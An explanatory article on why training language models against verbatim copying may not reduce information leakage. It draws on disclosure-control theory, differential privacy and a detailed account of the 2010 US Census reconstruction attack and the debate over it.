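# Why Less Verbatim Copying May Not Mean Less Information Leakage from Trained Models

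## Copying, disclosure and how each is measured

Developers train a language model on a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Much of that text concerns real people, such as their addresses, their court cases, or what they wrote on a forum about an illness. A trained model sometimes reproduces passages of it word for word. To make this rarer, developers filter the model's output, change the quantity that training minimizes, or train the model further with rewards for rewording.

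Verbatim leakage occurs when a model's output reproduces a stretch of its training text exactly or almost exactly. Information leakage occurs when access to a model improves an outsider's guesses about a record because the developer trained on that record. Techniques against copying aim to reduce verbatim leakage, and their effect on information leakage has to be measured separately. For any given technique, researchers may have found that information leakage fell or that it remained, or nobody may have measured it.

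Statistical agencies faced this problem long before language models existed. A census office publishes tables instead of completed forms, but Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* that an outsider can rebuild individual records from such tables. Much of the vocabulary for leakage without copying comes from the agencies and the computer scientists who criticized them.

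### How a model produces text, and tests for copying

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The patient tested positive for", a model might give "influenza" a probability of 0.3 and "HIV" 0.2, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. To generate text, a program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest probability, so the same prompt always produces the same output. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the output varies from run to run.

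The usual test for copying is a form of training data extraction, the recovery of training text from a model. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) defines it as splitting a known training passage into a prefix and a suffix, prompting the model with the prefix, and checking whether the continuation matches the suffix token for token. The lengths are set by convention. Some earlier studies used prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens and required the next 50 tokens to match, while others used 32 tokens for each part. Most used greedy decoding, which takes little compute because each passage needs only one run, and recorded a yes or no for each passage.

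The yes-or-no result of a greedy decoding test can mislead. Suppose the model gives nearly all the probability to the right token at 49 of 50 positions, and at the remaining one gives the right token 0.45 and a rival 0.55. Greedy decoding picks the rival, so the test records no copying, yet someone who samples from the model gets the whole passage in about 45% of attempts. Probabilistic extraction accounts for this by multiplying the model's probabilities for the successive tokens of the suffix, which gives the chance of generating it exactly. The passage counts as extracted if that chance reaches a chosen threshold. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes both measures. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats greedy decoding as the extreme case with a threshold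 of 100%. It also notes that a longer prefix can raise the probability of a memorized suffix, but that a tester cannot extract arbitrary text just by lengthening the prefix.

Because the token probabilities are multiplied together, small changes in a model can also greatly change the chance of an exact copy. If each of a passage's 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, sampling yields the passage about 60% of the time. At 0.95 per token, the figure falls to under 8%, although the model still assigns the correct token a high probability at every position.

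Exact matching misses near-copies, so researchers also use ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words or tokens that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its simplest form, the score is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the training text. If the training sentence is "The patient tested positive for HIV in March", the output "The patient tested negative for HIV in March" shares seven of its eight words and scores 0.875. The output "HIV was found in her blood this spring" shares only "HIV" and "in", and scores 0.25. The first output is false but scores higher than the second, which reveals the diagnosis, because ROUGE-L was designed to compare wording.

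### Disclosure and inference

Statistical agencies use the term "statistical disclosure control" for methods of publishing data without revealing confidential facts about individuals. Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, distinguish identity disclosure, which links a person's identity to a released record containing confidential information, from attribute disclosure, which links a confidential attribute, or an estimate of it, to the person. An outsider can achieve attribute disclosure without finding the person's record. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) gives the example of a data set in which all ten 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in one postal code have cancer. Nobody can tell which of the ten records belongs to which man, but the data still reveal each man's diagnosis.

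Some practitioners add inferential disclosure, which occurs when the released data let someone determine a characteristic of a person more accurately than they otherwise could. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *What types of disclosures can take place and be managed* notes that disclosure control is not meant to prevent it. The category is very wide, since nearly every useful statistic improves some guess about someone. Information leakage is narrower and covers only improvements that come from the person's own record.

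Machine learning research has its own two terms, membership inference and attribute inference. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. If a developer trained a model only on notes from an HIV clinic, membership amounts to a diagnosis. Attribute inference means guessing an unknown attribute of a person whose other attributes are known, as when an attacker knows someone's name, age and town and tries to guess their illness.

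A membership inference attack scores each candidate record, for instance by how much more probable the text is under the target model than under a reference model, which stands in for a model trained without that record. The attack flags records that score above a threshold as members of the training set. The true positive rate is the share of training records it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unused records it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to increase both rates, and plotting them against each other at every threshold gives a curve. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

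AUC averages over all records, so it can be close to chance even when an attack reliably identifies some of them. Suppose there are 1,000 training records and 1,000 unused ones. Fifty of the training records score above every unused record, and the other 950 have scores that look just like those of unused ones. The AUC is 0.525, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, yet an attacker can identify those fifty records with no false positives. Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which in this example is 5% at a false positive rate of zero. A low false positive rate also matters because most candidates were usually never in the training data. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidates were in it, an attack with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 10% would flag 500 candidates correctly and 9,900 wrongly.

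### Dalenius's goal and the comparison that replaced it

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a standard for disclosure control under which access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without access. Dwork and Naor's *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010) proved that no useful database can meet this standard in general.

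In their example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. An attacker knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little about her height on its own, but the attacker can calculate it using the average from the database.

The proof generalizes the anecdote. Readers of a useful release learn something they could not have predicted, such as whether a certain published count is even or odd. Somebody who knows the data could give the attacker the hint "Terry Gross has the illness exactly if the count is even." The hint is useless until the count is published, when it lets the attacker work out whether Gross has the illness. Dwork and Naor do the same with longer strings, extracting a nearly random string from what readers learn and using it to mask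 the secret, as a one-time pad masks a message. Noise in the release does not block the attack as long as readers still learn approximately right answers, because a technique related to error-correcting codes recovers the same mask from slightly different answers.

The theorem rules out a promise that covers whatever an attacker may already know, but it doesn't establish how often real attackers hold damaging side information. Dwork and Naor themselves describe their attacker, who receives such a hint, as "arguably contrived". Dalenius's standard is too strict even without such hints. The first Cancer Prevention Study followed volunteers from 1959 to 1972 and established that smoking causes lung cancer, so insurers could then charge smokers more. By Dalenius's standard, the study violated the privacy of every smoker, including those born after it ended.

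Terry Gross need not be in the height database either, which suggested replacing the absolute guarantee with a relative one. Under the relative guarantee, any outcome should be about as likely whether or not a given person's data are in the database. Dwork and Naor credit this change to Cynthia Dwork and Frank McSherry. Abowd and colleagues call the corresponding test leave-one-out inference. It compares what an outsider can infer about a person from the actual release with what the outsider could infer if that person's record had been absent. In their example, Charlie, a lifelong smoker, took part in the cancer study. His premium rises because of the findings, but the findings would have been the same without him, so the study did not breach his confidentiality. It would have been a breach if the researchers had published the records and his insurer had found Charlie's among them with a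 diagnosis of lung cancer, because the insurer could not have found the diagnosis there without his record.

A population-level inference about a person is one that would work without that person's record. Abowd and colleagues admit that exempting such inferences can be counterintuitive, because some of them do harm. They leave that harm to policymakers: a legislature or an agency may decide not to collect or publish certain statistics, even where no individual's record makes a difference. This division is reasonable for a census bureau that has promised its respondents confidentiality, but it means that a person can still be harmed by what others can now guess about them, even when no leakage is found.

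Leave-one-out is one of several ways to measure disclosure, which *An In-Depth Examination* sorts into three types using a medical analogy. Absolute risk is how likely an attacker is to be right about a person after the release, like a patient's overall chance of dying. A prior-to-posterior comparison sets the attacker's belief after the release against the belief before it, like the chance of dying before and after a treatment. A counterfactual comparison sets the world with the person's record against the world without it, like a treatment group against a placebo group. Absolute risk is a poor measure of disclosure. In 2010, 89% of Montana's population was white, so anyone can guess a Montanan's race with 89% accuracy, and an agency that counted this as a disclosure would have to suppress the state's demographics. Absolute risk would also make a meaningless release look dangerous if the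 attacker were a neighbour who already knew everything about the person. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) similarly argues for looking at the change in belief, because if the change is negligible, so is the risk that the release adds. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2026), in *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*, make the more general point that a data holder can only limit what a release adds to the information available from other sources.

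For machine learning, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, take over a definition of memorization with the same structure. Train many models with record $i$ and many without it, and compare how well the two groups predict that record on average:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \text{average performance on } i \text{ with } i \text{ in training} \;-\; \text{average performance on } i \text{ without it}$$

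The definition does not depend on output text, so a model can memorize a record in this sense and never output it. A model can also reproduce text that scores low. If a thousand web pages carry the same paragraph, a model may reproduce it perfectly, but deleting one of the pages changes nothing, so the score for that page is near zero. Where the repeated text concerns one person, the comparison has to remove everything about that person, or it will miss the leak. A direct calculation needs about as many training runs as there are records. Even an estimator that leaves out random groups of records at a time takes hundreds or thousands of runs on large data sets, which is hard to do for a large language model.

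### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns the relative guarantee into mathematics. Let $K$ be a randomized procedure that takes in a data set and gives out something public, such as a noisy table or a trained model. $K$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[K(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[K(D_2) \in S]$$

for all data sets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ by the presence of at most one record, and for every set $S$ of possible outputs. The parameter epsilon sets the strength of the promise. At 0.1, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. At 1 the factor is 2.7, and at 10 it is about 22,000, which is hardly a promise at all. For a group of $c$ people, or one person with $c$ records, the exponent becomes $c\varepsilon$. Training algorithms that satisfy the formula exist for language models, at a price in accuracy and computation.

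Several papers translate the formula into an attacker's beliefs. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) compares what an attacker concludes with and without person $i$'s data, and proves that the two sets of beliefs differ by at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$, whatever the attacker knew beforehand. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) also allows any prior beliefs, including that people's records are related. Bounding how much an attacker's beliefs change from before the release to after it requires extra assumptions. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) explains that part of this change comes from general knowledge, which can't be separated from the individual's contribution without such assumptions. A common assumption is that the attacker is "strong", meaning that they already know every record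 except the target's and so have nothing general left to learn.

### A patient's diagnosis, copied and reworded

Suppose a developer trains a model on a clinic's notes, and an outsider asks the model about a named patient. The model outputs "HIV positive" with probability 0.9 if the patient has HIV and with probability 0.1 if the patient does not. Based on what the outsider already knows, there is a 10% chance that the patient has HIV.

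Suppose 1,000 patients look the same to the outsider, and 100 of them have HIV. The model outputs the phrase for 90 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900. When the phrase appears, the patient is therefore as likely as not to have HIV, and the outsider's belief rises from 10% to 50%. The belief changes because the model outputs the phrase at different rates for the two groups, 0.9 and 0.1. By Bayes's rule, the odds after the output equal the odds before it (1 to 9) times the ratio of those rates (9), which gives even odds.

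Now the developer trains the model against copying, and it outputs "carries the virus that causes AIDS" wherever it would have output "HIV positive", at the same rates of 0.9 and 0.1. A test for the exact phrase finds no copying, but the outsider who reads the new phrase still arrives at a probability of 50%. Spreading the output over three paraphrases, each a third as frequent as the original phrase, would not help, because each would keep the ratio of 9 between the two rates.

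Suppose instead that training also lowers the rate for patients who do have HIV from 0.9 to 0.5. Then the model produces the phrase for 50 patients with HIV and 90 without, and the belief rises only to 50 in 140, or about 36%. Information is lost here because the output is less strongly linked to the patient's condition, not because it is a paraphrase. Vaguer wording can also weaken that link. If the model outputs "has a chronic illness" for 90% of the patients with HIV and 50% of those without, the ratio is 1.8 and the belief reaches only 17%. Rewording preserves information when the new words apply to the same people at the same rates, and removes some when they fit others too.

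The model leaks nothing about the diagnosis only if it outputs "HIV positive" at the same rate for patients who have HIV and those who do not. Making the rate for patients with HIV as low as possible would also leak information. If the model output the phrase for 1% of patients with HIV and still for 10% of those without it, the phrase would be evidence against HIV, and the outsider's belief that the patient has HIV would fall to about 1% on reading it.

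This prior-to-posterior comparison doesn't show whether the patient's own note caused the change. Suppose a model trained without that note outputs "HIV positive" at a rate of 0.1 whether or not the patient has HIV. Then the whole rise to 50% comes from the note and counts as information leakage. But suppose the outsider's prompt lists the patient's medicines, including several antiretroviral drugs. A model trained without the note might reach the same rates of 0.9 and 0.1 from general medical knowledge. The leave-one-out comparison would then show no leakage, although the outsider has learned just as much.

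Differential privacy limits the ratio directly. Replacing a note that records HIV with one that does not removes one record and adds another, so the formula applies twice and the ratio can be at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$. With an epsilon of 0.5, a strong attacker's belief could rise from 10% to at most about 23%. The limit also covers paraphrases, because the set $S$ may be any set of outputs, including all those from which a reader would infer that the patient has HIV.

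### Secrets that are strings

Some secrets, such as randomly generated access keys and identity numbers, are useful to a thief only as the exact sequence of characters. A description such as "a nine-digit number issued in Ohio" is not enough. For these secrets, less copying can mean less disclosure, but the test must also catch leaks that an exact match misses. An output with eight of nine digits right fails an exact match, yet it leaves a thief only 81 candidates to try, even if the thief doesn't know which digit is wrong. A model may also write the digits out as words. And someone who can see token probabilities can have the model score a list of candidates and try the most probable ones first, even if the model never outputs the number.

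A diagnosis, a salary or a criminal conviction is different, because it can be stated in many ways. Many records contain both kinds of secret, such as a clinical note with a patient number and an illness. Training against copying could plausibly protect the number while leaving the illness as easy to learn from the model as before. A single copying rate for the whole note would not show this difference.

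Under the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. This assessment must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board suggests that regulators take into account tests for membership and attribute inference as well as for regurgitation of training text. It also notes that measures on a model's outputs may make personal data harder to obtain by query without reducing the risk of direct extraction.

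## The 2010 US Census: records rebuilt from swapped and aggregated data

The US Census Bureau counted 308,745,538 people in 2010 and published more than 150 billion statistics about them. It restricted individual records tightly, releasing only a 10% sample and giving no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. Its rules for tables were looser, and it published many of them for single census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps, because statisticians commonly assumed that combining people's data into totals protected their privacy enough. Abowd and colleagues, who worked for the Bureau as employees or contractors, tested this assumption by trying to reconstruct individual records from the tables.

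### Swapping and block tables

Before it made any tables, the Bureau exchanged the locations of some households, a technique called swapping that it had used in every census since 1990. It has never released the program. Ballesteros, Dwork and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census*, pieced together the procedure from the Bureau's publications, court documents and conversations with its staff. Within each state, the Bureau gave every household a probability of being swapped, with higher probabilities for households whose characteristics were rare in their neighbourhood. It exchanged the location of each selected household with that of another, typically elsewhere in the same county, that had the same number of people and of adults. The share of households it swapped is still secret. Ballesteros and colleagues used 2% and 10% as plausible low and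 high values.

Suppose a White man of 68 lives alone on a block where everyone else is Black. The Bureau swaps his household with that of a Black woman who lives alone elsewhere in the county. Both blocks keep the right number of households, adults and children. But the tables for his block now count the woman instead of him, and an outsider who looks there for a man of his age finds nobody. The outsider also can't tell which households the Bureau swapped, so any record that seems to belong to a particular person might belong to someone else.

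The Bureau then aggregated the swapped records into tables. The country had 6.2 million inhabited blocks with about 50 residents on average, but some had only one, so there were no other records to combine with that resident's. For one such block in Yankton, South Dakota, one table shows that the resident was White, another that he was a White man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. Together, the tables give a fuller description of him than any one of them does.

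### Turning the tables into equations

Abowd and colleagues extended this to the whole country. They used 34 of the 180 published table sets, all of which count people by some combination of sex, age, race and ethnicity. The 2010 Census had 63 possible answers on race, because people could tick one or more of six categories, and two on ethnicity, Hispanic or not Hispanic. Together, the block tables distinguish 38 age groups, with single years up to 21 and wider ranges after that. With two options for sex, that makes 2 × 38 × 63 × 2 = 9,576 possible kinds of person. The records for a block amount to a count of how many people of each kind live there.

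Let $x_{s,a,r,e}$ be the unknown number of residents with sex $s$, age group $a$, race $r$ and ethnicity $e$. Every published count is a sum of some of these unknowns. The tables of sex by age, for instance, supply equations of the form

$$\sum_{r,e} x_{s,a,r,e} = \text{number of residents of sex } s \text{ in age group } a$$

and the race table supplies others that sum over sex, age and ethnicity. The unknowns must be whole numbers and can't be negative. Mathematicians call this kind of problem an integer program, and commercial software can solve it. Abowd and colleagues ran such software across the country and kept the first solution it found for each area.

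The tables supply roughly 800 independent counts per inhabited block, far fewer than the 9,576 unknowns. Normally that would leave an enormous number of solutions, but most of the counts for a small block are zero. Because the unknowns can't be negative, every unknown in a zero count must also be zero.

Block 1001 in tract 51.03 of Jefferson County, Alabama, shows how quickly this narrows things down. It had 16 residents. The tables show four White residents, twelve Black residents, nobody of any other race and no Hispanic residents, which leaves 2 × 38 × 2 = 152 unknowns. The tables of sex by age show residents in only 13 combinations of sex and age group, which leaves 26. Separate tables of sex by age for White non-Hispanic residents and for Black residents settle the rest. Three women, for example, are aged 55 to 59, and the tables count one White and two Black women in that range. Only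 one list of 16 people fits every count:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Men and boys | 67–69 | 1, 17, 30–34, 45–49, 55–59 |
| Women | 55–59, 70–74 (two) | 18, 30–34, 35–39, 45–49, 55–59 (two), 75–79 |

The only man aged 67 to 69 on the block is White. Anyone who knows that a man of 68 lives at an address there can look up his race in the tables. Without the tables, they would probably have guessed wrong, because most of his neighbours are Black. Had he not taken part in the census, the tables would include no man of his age, so they would not reveal his race. Unless the Bureau swapped his household in from elsewhere, the tables therefore leak his race by the leave-one-out comparison, even though his record appears in none of them.

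### Knowing when the solution is right

The equations for some blocks have more than one solution. Suppose the tables for a block show a Black woman and an Asian woman aged 30 to 34, and a Black man and an Asian man aged 40 to 44. One woman and one man are Hispanic, and one of these two is Black and the other Asian. Either the Black woman and the Asian man are Hispanic, or the Asian woman and the Black man are. Both versions fit every count but disagree on all four residents' ethnicity, so an outsider who picked one at random could be wrong about everyone.

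Abowd and colleagues therefore wrote another integer program, which puts an upper limit on what they call solution variability, the share of records that can differ between two solutions for the same block. It was zero for 70% of inhabited blocks, meaning that only one set of records fits each block's tables. These blocks were mostly small and held 97 million people, just under a third of the population. Across the whole country, at most 20.1% of records could differ between any solution and the swapped file. Only race and ethnicity remained uncertain, because the tables fix the number of people of each sex in each of the 38 age groups.

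This calculation uses only published data, so an outsider can tell which blocks they have solved exactly. When Abowd and colleagues left out two of the 34 table sets, the number of people in exactly solved blocks fell by 14 million, to 83 million. Their attack used about 5 billion of the 150 billion published statistics, so a larger one could solve more blocks.

The reconstruction was much less accurate on exact ages. Of the rebuilt records, 91.9% matched an original census record from the same block on sex, age group, race and ethnicity, but only 46.6% matched when exact age replaced age group.

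### Attaching names

Rebuilt records have no names, so to attach them an attacker needs a file of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, like those data brokers sell. The attacker works out the block from each address, looks there for a rebuilt record with the same sex and age, and copies its race and ethnicity into the file. Abowd and colleagues let each record match only once. They chose race and ethnicity as an example. They note that people might care more about other census answers, such as whether a child is adopted or a couple is same-sex, but they did not try to reconstruct those.

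Abowd and colleagues ran the attack with two files. One combined data that the Bureau had bought from four companies between 2009 and 2011. Its quality was poor, and only 106 million of its 289 million records had the person's correct block, sex and age group. The other simulated an attacker with excellent information by taking the block, sex and age of 276 million people from the census itself. For each file, they checked the race and ethnicity they had inferred against people's original answers and calculated precision, the share of matched people for whom the inference was right.

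With the excellent file, the attack matched 268 million people and was right about 208 million of them, a precision of 77.9%. Guessing that everybody has the most common race and ethnicity on their block was nearly as precise, at 76.6%. With the commercial file, guessing was more precise than the attack, at 45.9% against 41.2%.

Swapping also seems to have made hardly any difference. When Abowd and colleagues skipped the reconstruction and matched names to the Bureau's own records, precision was 86.1% with the original records and 85.3% with the swapped ones. Precision was well below 100% even with the original records because several people on a block may share a sex and age, so the match may attach a neighbour's race.

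### Why the averages mislead

Most Americans live among people of their own race and ethnicity, so a national average mostly reflects people whose race anyone could guess from their address. That guess is a population-level inference, so it doesn't count as leakage. A full leave-one-out comparison would have required Abowd and colleagues to repeat the swapping, the tables and the attack once for each person, or at least for a large sample, which was too much computation.

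Instead, the study looked at people for whom the comparison is easy because they are the only ones on their block with their sex and age group, and their race and ethnicity differ from the most common on the block. If such a person's record were missing, the attacker would find no matching record, and a guess based on the neighbours would usually be wrong. The exactly solved blocks contain about 3.4 million such people. With the excellent file, the attack's precision for them was 95.2%. Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity was right for 2.5% of them, and guessing at random in proportion to the block's mix was right for 20.2%.

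These people make up only 1.2% of the records in the excellent file. Even if the attack were right about all of them and the guess about none, the national averages would differ by barely more than one percentage point. The attack also gets some people who resemble their neighbours wrong, because it attaches the wrong neighbour's record, while the simple guess gets them right. These mistakes hide much of the attack's advantage on other people. The attack's precision also exceeded 50% for a larger group, the 23.8 million people who lived on blocks with fewer than 100 residents and differed from their block's most common value. That was at least 32.6 percentage points higher than the proportional guess.

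The 95% figure covers only the 2.4 million people for whom the attack found a match, and the attack got 2.3 million of them right. The other 950,000 or so people in the group, more than a quarter of it, had no counterpart of their sex and age in the swapped file. Swapping protected them, although the national average doesn't show this effect. Abowd and colleagues also selected the group by people's original answers, which an attacker can't see. An attacker would have to look for rebuilt records that stand out on their block, and some of those stand out only because the Bureau swapped them in. The attacker's precision could therefore be lower.

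With the commercial file, precision for the same kind of person was 95.4%, but that figure covers only records with the person on the right block. Someone who bought the file in 2010 could not have known which records those were. So the evidence that the tables leaked people's answers is strong, but it is less clear how many people a real attacker could have confidently exposed.

### The critics

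The Bureau began releasing early results in 2019, and several researchers objected that the attack was no better than guessing. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper filled 10,000 artificial blocks with people whose ages and sexes they drew at random from national figures. They then drew a second random set of residents to stand in for the reconstruction, and assumed that its race and ethnicity would be right 78% of the time, the average share of people who have their block's most common value. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) reports that 41% of these records matched on every attribute, compared with 45% in the Bureau's attack with commercial data. Abowd and colleagues reply that the simulation inflated the match rate by letting one record match many people.

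Francis went further and used real data. The Bureau had applied the new protection system it was building for 2020 to the 2010 records, so that users could judge the results. Francis used the resulting tables to guess that each person had the most common race and ethnicity on their block. The guess was right 75% of the time for 98% of people, and almost always right for 11%, who lived on blocks where everyone had the same race and ethnicity. The guess required only an address, whereas the Bureau's attack also needed a sex and an age. Francis argued that if inferring someone's race from census tables is a breach of privacy, the new system doesn't prevent it, and if it isn't, the Bureau's attack hadn't demonstrated a breach.

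He also pointed out that rebuilding records proves little by itself. Anyone who knows how many men and women are in a large population can reconstruct a table whose only column is sex almost perfectly, without harming anyone's privacy.

Both points are fair criticisms of the national averages. But Francis added that it would help if the Bureau could identify cases where the attack revealed substantially more than the data were supposed to reveal statistically. The 3.4 million people who differ from their neighbours are such cases. Francis's method is wrong about them almost by definition, while the attack is nearly always right when it finds a match. Kenny and colleagues predicted people's race from their names and census tables, and found that the 2020 system barely affected the predictions. Abowd and colleagues make the same reply to them, that these predictions are also population-level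 inferences.

In *Escalation of Commitment*, Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024) criticized each step separately. They showed that most of the reconstruction needs no integer programming. For example, the tables for one Manhattan block count 50 women aged 22 to 24, two of them Hispanic. Of the 50, 44 are White, five are Asian, and one is of "other" race. The tables count 43 as White and not Hispanic, so one of the White women is Hispanic. The block has no Asian Hispanic residents, so the second Hispanic woman must be the one whose race is "other". By Muralidhar and Ruggles's count, such arithmetic recovers every resident's record on 88% of inhabited blocks. They conclude that the Bureau's claim that advances in technology had weakened swapping was false.

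They may well be right about the Bureau's explanation, but as Abowd and colleagues point out, an attack that anyone can do by hand is a bigger problem for confidentiality. Muralidhar and Ruggles counter that an outsider can rebuild only the swapped records, so vulnerable people remain protected. That appears to be true for the 950,000 people whom the attack could not match, but it is false for the 2.3 million whose race and ethnicity it got right.

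Their objection to the matching is stronger. Suppose ten White, non-Hispanic women aged 22 to 24 live on a block. The tables don't distinguish them, so the attack pairs their names with the ten rebuilt records arbitrarily. All ten pairs then pass the check, because all ten women have the same race and ethnicity. The Bureau had described such cases as confirmed reidentifications. Muralidhar and Ruggles call this circular, because the identity in the "confirmed" record came from the attacker's own file. They calculate that only 17.4% of the population is unique on a block by sex and age group, which would make about 80% of the Bureau's matches arbitrary. Abowd and colleagues put the unique share at 44%, but they also count people who are unique by exact age.

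Whichever figure is used, the national totals are a poor measure of how many people an attacker could single out. The objection doesn't affect the result for people who are unique on their block, since there is only one record to pair with each name. The check isn't circular for them either, because the attacker's file contained no race or ethnicity. The agencies' term for this is attribute disclosure, and calling it "reidentification" was unhelpful.

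Muralidhar and Ruggles also observe that nobody has documented a real reidentification from published census tables. That suggests such attacks are rare, though someone who carried one out for private use would have little reason to announce it.

### Suppression, heavier swapping and the 2020 system

For the 2020 Census, the Bureau replaced swapping with a system based on differential privacy. The system adds random noise to the counts and then adjusts the results so that no count is negative and the totals for smaller areas add up to those for larger ones. Abowd and colleagues applied it to the 2010 records, separately applied swapping at rates of 5% and 50%, and repeated their attack on each version. The table shows the results for the 3.4 million people who differ from their neighbours, when the attack uses the excellent attacker file.

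| What the attacker uses | People matched | Race and ethnicity right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 3,364,000 | 3,364,000 | 100% |
| Tables as published in 2010 | 2,418,000 | 2,301,000 | 95.2% |
| Tables after 5% swapping | 3,194,000 | 3,111,000 | 97.4% |
| Tables after 50% swapping | 2,014,000 | 1,568,000 | 77.9% |
| Tables from the 2020 system | 671,000 | 147,000 | 21.8% |
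| Guess in proportion to the block's mix | 2,418,000 | 488,000 | 20.2% |
| Guess of the block's commonest value | 2,418,000 | 61,000 | 2.5% |

The 5% experiment protected fewer people than the actual 2010 procedure, probably because it did not concentrate on small blocks as the Bureau's did. Even with half of all households swapped, the attacker was right about more than three quarters of the people matched, and the tables were far less accurate than those from the 2020 system on most measures. Only the 2020 system reduced precision to about the level of a proportional guess. It also cut the number of matches by more than two thirds compared with the published tables, because it adds noise to the counts by sex and age that the matching depends on.

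Counting copied records would give a misleading picture of this system. It makes its tables from artificial records, and 36.7% of these (113 million) match an original record from the same block on sex, age group, race and ethnicity. Many of these apparent copies presumably describe kinds of people common enough that a block has several of them. The attack did hardly better than chance on the people whose records would tell an attacker something new.

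The 1980 Census protected people through suppression, leaving out counts that might expose someone. Abowd and colleagues tested a version of the 1980 rules on the four main tables for redistricting, the redrawing of voting districts. The rules removed up to 87.7% of these tables at block level. States need the block tables to assemble districts of nearly equal population whose boundaries don't exist yet. Even this much suppression would not be safe, because the 1980 rules did not require the agency to hide the further counts that would prevent readers from working out a hidden one. For example, if an agency hides the number of Asian residents on a block but publishes the total and the number of everyone else, a reader can find the hidden number by subtraction.

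The 2020 system also has drawbacks. Muralidhar and Ruggles list implausible results in its data, including people living in blocks entirely under water, blocks with children but no adults, and blocks with households but no people. They also object to the value of epsilon. The Bureau began with 4.2 but raised it several times after users complained about accuracy, reaching 39.91 for the data on individuals. At that value the guarantee is nearly worthless, because one record may change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷.

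The low precision in the table therefore measures how one attack performed, and the formal guarantee alone would permit a much more successful one. How much more successful depends partly on how one translates epsilon into risk. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025), which includes the 2020 Census among its case studies, compares a standard analysis, which allows attribute inference to beat the baseline by more than 99 percentage points, with its own worst-case bound, which allows 52. Abowd and colleagues measured information leakage for the 2020 system and found that it fell, but a stronger attack could still find more.

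### Swapping as a form of differential privacy

One of the Bureau's reasons for dropping swapping was that it came with no mathematical guarantee. Bailie and colleagues proved that a version of it can have one. Their algorithm sorts households into groups that match on chosen characteristics, such as county, number of people and number of adults. Within each group, it selects every household with the same probability $p$ and shuffles the locations of those selected. At ordinary swap rates, the algorithm satisfies differential privacy with

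$$\varepsilon = \ln(b+1) - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $b$ is the number of households in the largest group that contains any variety. If that group has 10,000 households, epsilon is about 12.2 at a swap rate of 5% and 9.2 at 50%.

Comparing these much lower values with 39.91 is misleading. Swapping leaves many counts unchanged, such as the number of adults on each block and the characteristics of the whole county's population. Bailie and colleagues call such counts invariants. Their guarantee compares only data sets with the same invariants, so it doesn't cover anything the invariants themselves reveal. In an extreme case, an agency could match households on so many characteristics that it only ever swapped identical ones. The formula would then give an epsilon of zero, the best possible value, although the published tables would be exactly the same as without swapping.

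The 2020 system also has invariants, but far fewer, including each state's population and the number of housing units on each block. Bailie and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two epsilons directly. Their theorem also doesn't apply to what the Bureau did in 2010, when it was more likely to swap unusual households and used a procedure that is still partly secret. The theorem does show that swapping and differential privacy aren't opposites, but it gives no reason to doubt the attack's results. Abowd and colleagues could still infer most people's race and ethnicity correctly after swapping half of all households.

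### The order of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, banned "noise infusion", which it defines as adding random values to some entries in a data set. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), known as DAO 216-26, makes coarsening the preferred method of protection. Coarsening means publishing less detail, for instance by rounding, using ranges or combining groups. The order permits suppression as a last resort.

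The order doesn't mention swapping or synthetic data, but the Census Bureau counted both as noise infusion in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* in August 2026. According to the Data Foundation's *Accuracy Access and Confidentiality*, officials will still allow synthetic data for uses such as filling in missing answers, but not as the final protection for a published product. The ban applies to new products, so the 2020 tables stay as they are. In August the Bureau was still drafting guidelines for carrying out the order, and it expected the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, to comply fully by 2029.

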